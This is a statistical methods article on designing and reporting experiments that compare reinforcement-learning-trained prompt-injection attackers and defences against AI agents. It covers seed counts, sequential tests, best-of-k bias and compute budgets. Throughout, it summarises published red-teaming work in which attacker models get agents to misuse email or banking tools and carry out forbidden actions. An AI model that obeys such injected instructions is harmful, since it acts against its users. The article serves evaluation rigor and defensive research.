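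Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) built *AdaStop*, a group-sequential permutation test for reinforcement learning. They tried it on existing results from two algorithms that train a simulated robot to run. With up to five batches of four seeds, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 seeds per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of seeds needed 15 per algorithm for similar power.

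Very small batches can leave the test with almost no power. With two batches of two seeds, it can't reject the null hypothesis at the first look, and its power was 0.5%. Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing for at least 30 seeds in total, although most comparisons will stop earlier. They also tried the test on two simulated algorithms with the same average, where one was consistent and the other did very well in a tenth of its runs. The test found a difference in up to 20% of cases. An attack recipe that works in only a few runs resembles the second algorithm, so a team comparing averages should simulate its own case first.

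### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A group-sequential design needs a planned schedule, whereas always-valid tests let a team stop or continue at any time. An always-valid test can be understood as a series of bets. Several AI papers adopted or analysed these tests in 2026.

Suppose a team trains attackers in pairs, one from each arm. It starts with a stake of 1 and, before each pair, bets half its current stake that arm B's attacker will score higher. A win increases the stake by half, and a loss reduces it by half. If the recipes are equivalent, wins and losses are equally likely, so no stopping rule can make the bet profitable on average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the resulting bound, known as Ville's inequality, under which the chance of the stake ever reaching c is at most 1/c. The team can therefore reject equivalence at the 5% level if the stake reaches 20,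 however often it has checked the results.

To test in both directions, the team keeps a second stake on arm A and requires one of the two stakes to reach 40. Even if one arm wins every pair, this takes at least ten pairs. In the running example, arm B's attacker wins between 75% and 80% of the pairs, and the test needs roughly 20 to 30 pairs on average. This is more than the group-sequential design needs, partly because the bet does not account for the size of each win.

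Each bet must be on a new independent result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI models read financial charts, bets on scores for whole independent blocks because results within a block are related. In an attack experiment the block is the training run, so a team that bets on individual episodes from one attacker would repeat the mistake of pooling. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on the observed results, so a repeat of the same evaluation may stop at a different sample size.

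### Giving up early

A team can also stop when a difference looks unlikely. The protocol of a malaria trial, *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent*, allows this halfway through if the one-sided p-value is above 0.345. The rule is non-binding, so the researchers may continue anyway without raising the false positive rate. In the 20-seed schedule, the same rule would end about 65% of comparisons between equal arms after ten seeds. It would also wrongly end about 4% of comparisons in the running example, where arm B is better.

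Stopping individual runs is riskier. A run that has had no success for a long time may still start succeeding, even if it looks like a waste of compute. If an attacker starts with a success rate of 1 in 15,000, 72% of runs will have no success in their first 5,000 attempts. Nearly half of those would get one in the next 10,000.

If the team stops such runs, it has to keep them in the average. The simplest way is to test each stopped attacker as it is, which usually gives an ASR near zero, and count it as one of the S seeds. The stopping rule is then part of the training procedure, so it must be the same in both arms.

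To estimate how the recipe would perform without the rule, the team can continue a random quarter of the silent runs and count each of them four times in the average. Suppose 70% of runs are silent after 5,000 of 15,000 attempts. The average run then takes 9,750 attempts, which is 35% fewer, and the estimate of average ASR remains unbiased. However, the estimate is noisier because any silent run that starts succeeding late counts four times.

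Replacing dead runs with new seeds is a serious mistake. If 30% of runs reach an ASR of 60% and the rest stay at 0%, the recipe's average is 18%, but a team that keeps retraining until it has five live runs will report 60%. Reporting 60% is legitimate only if restarting is part of the recipe, and the team then has to count the compute for about 3.3 runs per live run.

Trimmed averages can hide the same information. The interquartile mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If four of 20 runs reach 60% and the others stay at zero, the interquartile mean is zero, although the mean of all 20 runs is 12%. If 16 of the 20 reach 60%, the interquartile mean is 60%, the same as if no run had failed. Patterson and colleagues point out that the interquartile mean is better suited to averaging over many different environments than over runs.

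### The best of several seeds

Some papers report only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues criticised this practice in 2017, and it makes arms with different numbers of seeds impossible to compare. If true rates follow a bell curve, the best one rises with the number of runs even though the recipe stays the same:

| Seeds | Best run above the average, in standard deviations | With a τ of 5 points | Chance of at least one take-off if 30% of runs take off |
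|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points | 66% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 97% |

If one team trains three seeds of a recipe and another trains ten seeds of the same recipe, the second team will have the best attacker 10 times out of 13, or 77% of the time.

For some questions, the best attacker is still the right one to measure. Someone attacking a product can train ten attackers and use the strongest, so a company testing its defence should do the same. The average would understate the danger, especially when most runs fail. The reported result should include the number of seeds, for example "the best of ten runs succeeds in 12% of attempts".

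Two recipes can also be compared by their best of k runs, as long as k is the same for both. A team with more than k seeds can use all of them. It sorts the S rates from lowest to highest and calculates

expected best of k = Σ C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(S, k) × x₍ᵢ₎

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rate and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the average best result over all possible groups of k runs. For five attackers at 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%, the expected best of three is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 11, or 9.1%. The estimate is noisy, because it depends mostly on the one or two strongest attackers.

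### Separate episodes for choosing and testing

Estimating the best attacker's ASR from the same episodes used to choose it tends to give too high a number. Suppose ten attackers all have a true ASR of 5%, and a team tests each one on 100 episodes. The highest measured ASR will be about 8.6% on average, by luck, while a fresh test of that attacker would give 5% on average. The team could instead run 200 episodes per attacker to choose the best one, then test it on 2,000 new episodes, which would measure an ASR of 5% with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

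Choosing among saved versions of one run causes the same bias. If a team saves 20 versions that are all equally good, the highest measured score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The team should choose a version using validation tasks and then test it on separate tasks. The arms also need the same number of saved versions and the same number of validation episodes, or one arm will have a better chance of finding a strong attacker.

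When a team chooses between recipes or settings, testing the winner on new episodes isn't enough, because luck in training also helped decide which one won. Suppose the team tries ten equally good learning rates with three seeds each, and τ is 5 points. Even with perfect testing, the winner's average will be about 4.4 points too high, which is almost as large as the gap between the arms in the running example. Running more episodes on the same three attackers would only confirm that those attackers are good. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage experiment, in which the team first chooses the settings and then retrains the chosen version for the final comparison, which has to use new seeds.

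## Published designs and three budgets worked through

Recent papers on attackers trained by reinforcement learning usually report thousands of test attempts and very few training runs. The table compares five attackers. Chen and colleagues developed AutoInject, and Yin and colleagues developed *PISmith*. Both groups also reran the older method RL-Hammer. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained SLINGSHOT, a small model that prompts a larger one to misuse its tools. The last row is the attacker used to test the defences in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*.

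| Experiment | Training runs per arm | Test tasks | Attempts per task | What the stated interval or spread covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, rerun by Yin and colleagues | Not stated | 1,700 | 10 | Not stated |
| RL-Hammer, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 3 | 8 or 16 | 1 | Seeds |
| AutoInject, main results | 1 short run for each task | 32 to 949 | Up to 260, during training | Tasks |
| AutoInject, transfer to new targets | 15 (3 seeds on each of 5 source tasks) | 8 or 16 | 1 | Seeds and source tasks |
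| *PISmith* | Not stated, but the query count fits 1 | 1,700 | 10 | Not stated |
| SLINGSHOT | Not stated, but the results describe 1 | 41 | 100 | Tasks |
| Attacker in *Activation Consistency Training* | The attempt count fits 1 | 108 | 8 | No interval beside the rates in the main text |

For the main AutoInject results, Chen and colleagues train a fresh attacker for every task, with at most 260 queries, and stop as soon as one attempt achieves both the planted goal and the user's own request. Their interval is calculated over tasks, and because each task has its own training run, it covers most of the luck in training. However, the 949 tasks reuse 97 user requests, so they are not fully independent. The reported rate is closer to an ASR@260 than to the success rate of a single attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the SLINGSHOT or PISmith figures.

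The table gives a spread across seeds only for the transfer tests. On nine combinations of target and task set, the standard deviation of RL-Hammer's ASR over three seeds was between 0 and about 7 points. These are the closest published measurements to the τ that a team needs for planning, but they are very rough because each attacker made only one attempt per task on 8 or 16 tasks. Its measured ASR could therefore change only in steps of 12.5 or 6.25 points, so three identical results are weak evidence that the true rates agree.

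Chen and colleagues compared the 15 AutoInject values with the three RL-Hammer values in a Mann-Whitney test. The smallest possible p-value with these sample sizes is 0.0025. But the 15 values come from only five source tasks, and values from the same source task probably resemble each other. If the resemblance is close, the test effectively compares five values with three, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.036. The researchers also picked the source tasks on which their attacks had succeeded most often, while the RL-Hammer values were not selected this way.

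### Budget 1: training runs are expensive

SLINGSHOT trains a 7-billion-parameter attacker to send messages to a 32-billion-parameter "operator" that controls tools such as email and online banking. An attack succeeds only if the operator carries out a specific forbidden action. Software checks whether it did, so judge errors don't affect the ASR. Training took 460 steps of 256 attempts each, or about 118,000 attempts, and used 156 GPU-hours on A100 chips.

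The finished attacker made 100 attempts at each of 41 held-out tasks and succeeded 67.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 55.1% to 77.2%. The interval is wide because the success rate varies so much between tasks. Its width implies a within-task correlation of nearly 0.6, so the 4,100 attempts give about as much information as 70 independent ones. With ten attempts per task instead of 100, the standard error would have risen only from 5.6 to about 5.8 percentage points. Even this interval may be too narrow, because Nellessen and Kachman produced their pool of 575 tasks by changing names and wording in a smaller set of handwritten scenarios, so results on different tasks may also be correlated.

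In one experiment, Nellessen and Kachman removed the partial credit that a judge model normally gives the attacker for a coherent strategy, even when the attack fails. Without this credit, the ASR was 58.5%, a drop of 8.5 points. They don't state the number of runs per arm, but they describe a single run with the credit and a single run without it.

The attacker with the extra credit also trained on conversations of up to three messages, while the other trained on single, longer messages. Both took the final test with one message. Nellessen and Kachman argue that this difference shouldn't matter, because a separate comparison of the two formats gave similar results, with ASR peaking at 77.4% for several messages and 73.1% for one. But that gap of 4.3 points is about half of the 8.5 they attribute to the reward, and it favours the same arm.

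How convincing the 8.5 points are depends on the claim:

- As a statement about these two attackers on these 41 tasks, the gap is solid. Its standard error is at most 1.1 points.
- For new tasks, it depends on how far the two attackers agree about which tasks are hard. If their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 3.6 points and the gap is significant. At 0.5, it is 5.6 points and the gap isn't.
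- For the two recipes, it depends on τ. If τ is 5 points, two runs of the same recipe differ by 8.5 points or more 23% of the time. If τ is 3 points, they do so less than 5% of the time.

Three seeds per arm would be enough to detect a gap of 8.5 points with 80% power only if τ were below about 2.7 points, and five seeds only if τ were below about 4.2.

τ may be moderate here, because the first success should come early in each run. Nellessen and Kachman chose training tasks on which the untrained attacker already succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts, so between 63% and 97% of the attacker's groups of 16 attempts would contain a success from the start. Half of the training attempts also faced an operator with a less cautious system prompt. But the RL-Hammer reruns and the jailbreaking study with five seeds both included spreads of around 7 points, so I wouldn't plan on a τ below 5 points.

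Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours and wants to repeat the reward comparison with the same message format in both arms. If a test attempt uses as much compute as a training attempt, testing an attacker 4,100 times takes about 5 GPU-hours. Training and testing one attacker takes about 161 GPU-hours, so the team can train and test six attackers, or three per arm. The last two columns give the smallest gap that each design detects with 80% power.

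| Design | GPU-hours | Seeds per arm | Smallest gap if τ is 3 points | Smallest gap if τ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length runs | 970 | 3 | 9.3 points | 15 points |
| Full-length runs | 1,610 | 5 | 6.2 points | 10 points |
| Full-length runs | 2,260 | 7 | 5.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Half-length runs, half as many tests | 970 | 6 | 5.5 points | 9.1 points |

Cutting the tests alone would not free enough GPU time for a seventh attacker, because halving them for all six full-length runs saves only about 16 GPU-hours, a tenth of what is needed.

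If 15 points is too large a gap, half-length runs are the best alternative on paper, but they may miss the effect. In the original experiment, both attackers improved quickly at first, and the one without the extra credit then levelled off earlier and lower. Much of the gap may therefore appear only in the second half of training. The team can check when the gap appears by comparing the learning curves of one full-length run per arm before committing the rest of the budget.

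A smaller attacker would probably save less than its size suggests. Three of the four GPUs generated text, and much of that text came from the 32-billion-parameter operator and judge, which would stay the same size. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, most of the running time was spent waiting for the target model.

Dropping arms helps a lot if the team had planned several. Besides the reward experiment, Nellessen and Kachman varied the message format and removed a penalty for gibberish. Six runs spread over four arms would leave some arms with a single seed. It is better to pick the most important comparison and describe the other results as observations about individual attackers.

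An existing project may also have runs that can be used to estimate τ without new training. Nellessen and Kachman mention that independent training runs discovered different versions of the same attack strategy. If some of those runs used the same recipe, testing each one for about 5 GPU-hours would give a first estimate of the spread in their success rates.

### Budget 2: test episodes are expensive

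The balance changes when the target is a commercial model with a fee for every query. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on all 949 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark for several cheaper models, but on only 144 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of the cost. AutoInject trains on the target itself, so it can need up to 247,000 queries for the full benchmark and up to 37,000 for the smaller set. At an assumed $0.50 per query, those maximums would cost about $123,000 and $19,000.

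The 144 tasks were the benchmark's banking section, where AutoInject succeeded more often against two other models than it did on the whole benchmark. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on 36.6% of the banking tasks but only 11.5% of the whole benchmark. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the rates were 97.7% and 48.0%. The 12.6% success rate against Claude on banking tasks may therefore be well above the rate on the full benchmark, and it shouldn't be compared directly with the 11.5% for GPT-5-nano. A random sample of 144 tasks from all four sections would have cost about the same and supported a claim about the whole benchmark.

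Now suppose a team trains its attackers against an open-weight stand-in at $100 per run and tests them on a commercial agent at $0.50 per attempt. (These prices are assumptions too.) It has $3,000 per arm and expects average success rates of 5% and 10%, as in the running example, but with a τ of 3 points. Both arms use the same tasks. With S seeds per arm, M tasks and K attempts by each attacker at each task, the variance of the difference between the arms is approximately

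2τ²/S + 2σ²(1 − r)/M + 2ν/(SMK)

The first term comes from randomness in training. The second comes from the choice of tasks, where σ² is the variance in difficulty between tasks and r is the correlation between the two arms' success rates across tasks. The third comes from randomness in individual attempts, where ν is the variance that remains once the attacker and the task are fixed. The calculation below uses a within-task correlation of 0.3 and an r of 0.8, and assumes that the same tasks are hard for all attackers in an arm. Every row costs exactly $3,000 per arm.

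| Seeds per arm | Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 15 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 15 | 200 | 1 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
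| 25 | 40 | 1 | 1.9 points | 5.5 points |

The first design spends $2,500 of its $3,000 on testing five attackers and still misses the 5-point gap more often than it should. Replacing the repeats with new tasks helps a little. Replacing them with new attackers helps much more, because the $450 that pays for 900 repeats could instead train three more attackers and test each on 100 tasks. The best design in the table does both, with 15 seeds instead of five and one attempt by each attacker at each of 200 tasks.

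Even when test episodes are expensive, a team can cut them too far, as in the last row. With 40 tasks, the result depends heavily on which tasks the team chose, and 25 seeds can't compensate for that. At these prices, the earlier allocation formula gives about 120 episodes per seed, which is close to the numbers in the best rows.

The table leaves out the cost of writing 200 good tasks. If the team has only 100 tasks, 20 seeds with one attempt per task is nearly as good.

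With $1,000 per arm, the best split is about six seeds with 130 tasks each, and the smallest detectable gap rises to about 7 points. The best alternative is to make a narrower claim. The team can compare the recipes on the open-weight stand-in, where attempts cost little, and pay for commercial queries only to measure the winning attacker. It would then have to state that recipe B is better *against the stand-in*, because the ranking may not carry over to other targets. SLINGSHOT succeeded in 56.0% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model it had never trained on. But on GPT-5 Nano, training made the attacker worse, with success falling from 2.6% without attack training to 0.3% with it.

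### Budget 3: runs take off or fail

Suppose most of the variation comes from whether a run learns a working attack at all. Recipe A produces one in 30% of runs and recipe B in 70%, and the successful attackers reach an ASR of around 60%. Each run takes 15,000 training attempts, as in *PISmith*, and the team has a budget of 40 runs.

Telling a successful attacker from a failed one takes very little testing. The team could run 50 episodes on 50 different tasks and count the run as a take-off if at least five succeed. An attacker with a true ASR of 1% would pass this test about once in 7,000 tries. One with an ASR of 20% would fail it about 2% of the time, and one at 60% practically never would. Fifty episodes add 0.3% to the cost of a run, so almost the entire budget can go to seeds. (If some runs end near 10%, the team needs a few hundred episodes to sort them reliably.)

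With 20 seeds per arm, the formula for comparing two proportions gives a power of about 73% to detect a difference between take-off rates of 30% and 70%, but Fisher's exact test has a power of only about 60%. Even by the formula, recipe B would have to take off in about 73% of runs for the power to reach 80%. The two recipes would then differ by 43 points in take-off rate, or about 26 points in average ASR, which is a very large difference to require from an experiment that trains 40 attackers.

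Stopping runs that show no sign of taking off after 7,500 attempts frees budget for new seeds, but whether this helps depends on when runs take off. The table uses the same formula to compare full-length runs with early stopping under two assumptions. In the first, a run that hasn't taken off yet is equally likely to do so at any point. In the second, nine out of ten take-offs happen in the first half of training.

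| Design | Seeds per arm | Take-offs counted for A and B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs at full length | 20 | 30% and 70% | 73% |
| Dead runs stop halfway, take-off equally likely at any time | 30 | 16% and 45% | 69% |
| Dead runs stop halfway, most take-offs early | 27 | 27% and 63% | 77% |

In the first scenario with stopping, the team saves 42% of the attempts for recipe A and 27% for recipe B, and trains 50% more attackers. It still ends up with slightly less power, because stopping early misses 46% of A's take-offs and 35% of B's, which shrinks the gap between the recipes from 40 to 29 points. If most take-offs come early, the team misses few of them, and the extra seeds raise power by about four points.

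Neither change is large, so I would run every seed to full length unless earlier runs show that late take-offs are rare.

A smaller attacker needs less compute per attempt, but it may also succeed less often before training, which would produce more dead runs. Better alternatives change the starting point. The team could prepare several attackers on an easier target, as in the curriculum study, and continue each one under both recipes. It could also follow SLINGSHOT and choose tasks with some early successes, mixing in an easier version of the target. The experiment would then support only the narrower claim that recipe B is better at improving an attacker that already has some success, but the outcomes would probably vary much less, and the budget would be closer to the first one.

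When an experiment compares defences, a dead run can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Activation Consistency Training* gave each attacker about 19,200 training attempts, a number based on how quickly attackers levelled off against undefended models. Successes are rarer at the start against a good defence, so the same number of attempts may not be enough. In the jailbreak tests, the attacker's success fell to nearly zero against the paper's preferred defence on three of five models. Either a strong defence or an attacker that failed to learn would produce that result, and a single run isn't enough to tell which happened. Training several attackers against each defence and reporting the strongest would be much more convincing.

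Even a large difference between defences may not be significant if τ is high. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same paper reports an ASR@8 of 37.0% against one defence and 57.4% against the other. With 108 tasks, the choice of tasks alone can't easily explain a gap of 20 points. But if each figure comes from one attacker, the gap is significant only if τ for ASR@8 is below about 6 points.

### What a paper should report

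Most of what readers need to judge such experiments costs nothing to publish:

1. The number of independent training runs in each arm, including failed, stopped and restarted runs. If there was only one, the paper should state that.
2. The result of every run, as successes out of attempts. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 36.57% on 144 tasks, which isn't a whole number of successes. It would fit 158 successes in 432, or three runs per task, but it would also fit 49 in 134 if ten tasks failed to finish. Raw counts would settle it.
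3. What the interval covers. Nellessen and Kachman do this well by stating that they resampled the 41 tasks, so a reader can see that the interval leaves out luck in training.
4. How the standard deviation was calculated. The RL-Hammer figures in one of Chen and colleagues' transfer tables fit division by the number of seeds, and those in another fit division by one less. With three seeds, the choice changes the result by 22%.
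5. The number of test tasks, the number of attempts at each, and how many separate scenarios the tasks came from. If cost forced the team to use a subset, the paper should also explain how it chose the subset.
6. Which saved version of the attacker took the final test, and whether the test tasks influenced that choice. SLINGSHOT's ASR peaked at 77.4% during training and was 67.0% in the final test, a larger difference than the one its reward experiment measured.
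7. Every difference between the arms, including message formats, training length and the amount of tuning.
8. The cost of one training run and of one test episode, as separate figures. *PISmith* lists its training and test queries separately, which lets another team work out how many seeds it could have trained instead.
9. The smallest difference that the experiment could have detected, next to any claim that a change made no difference.
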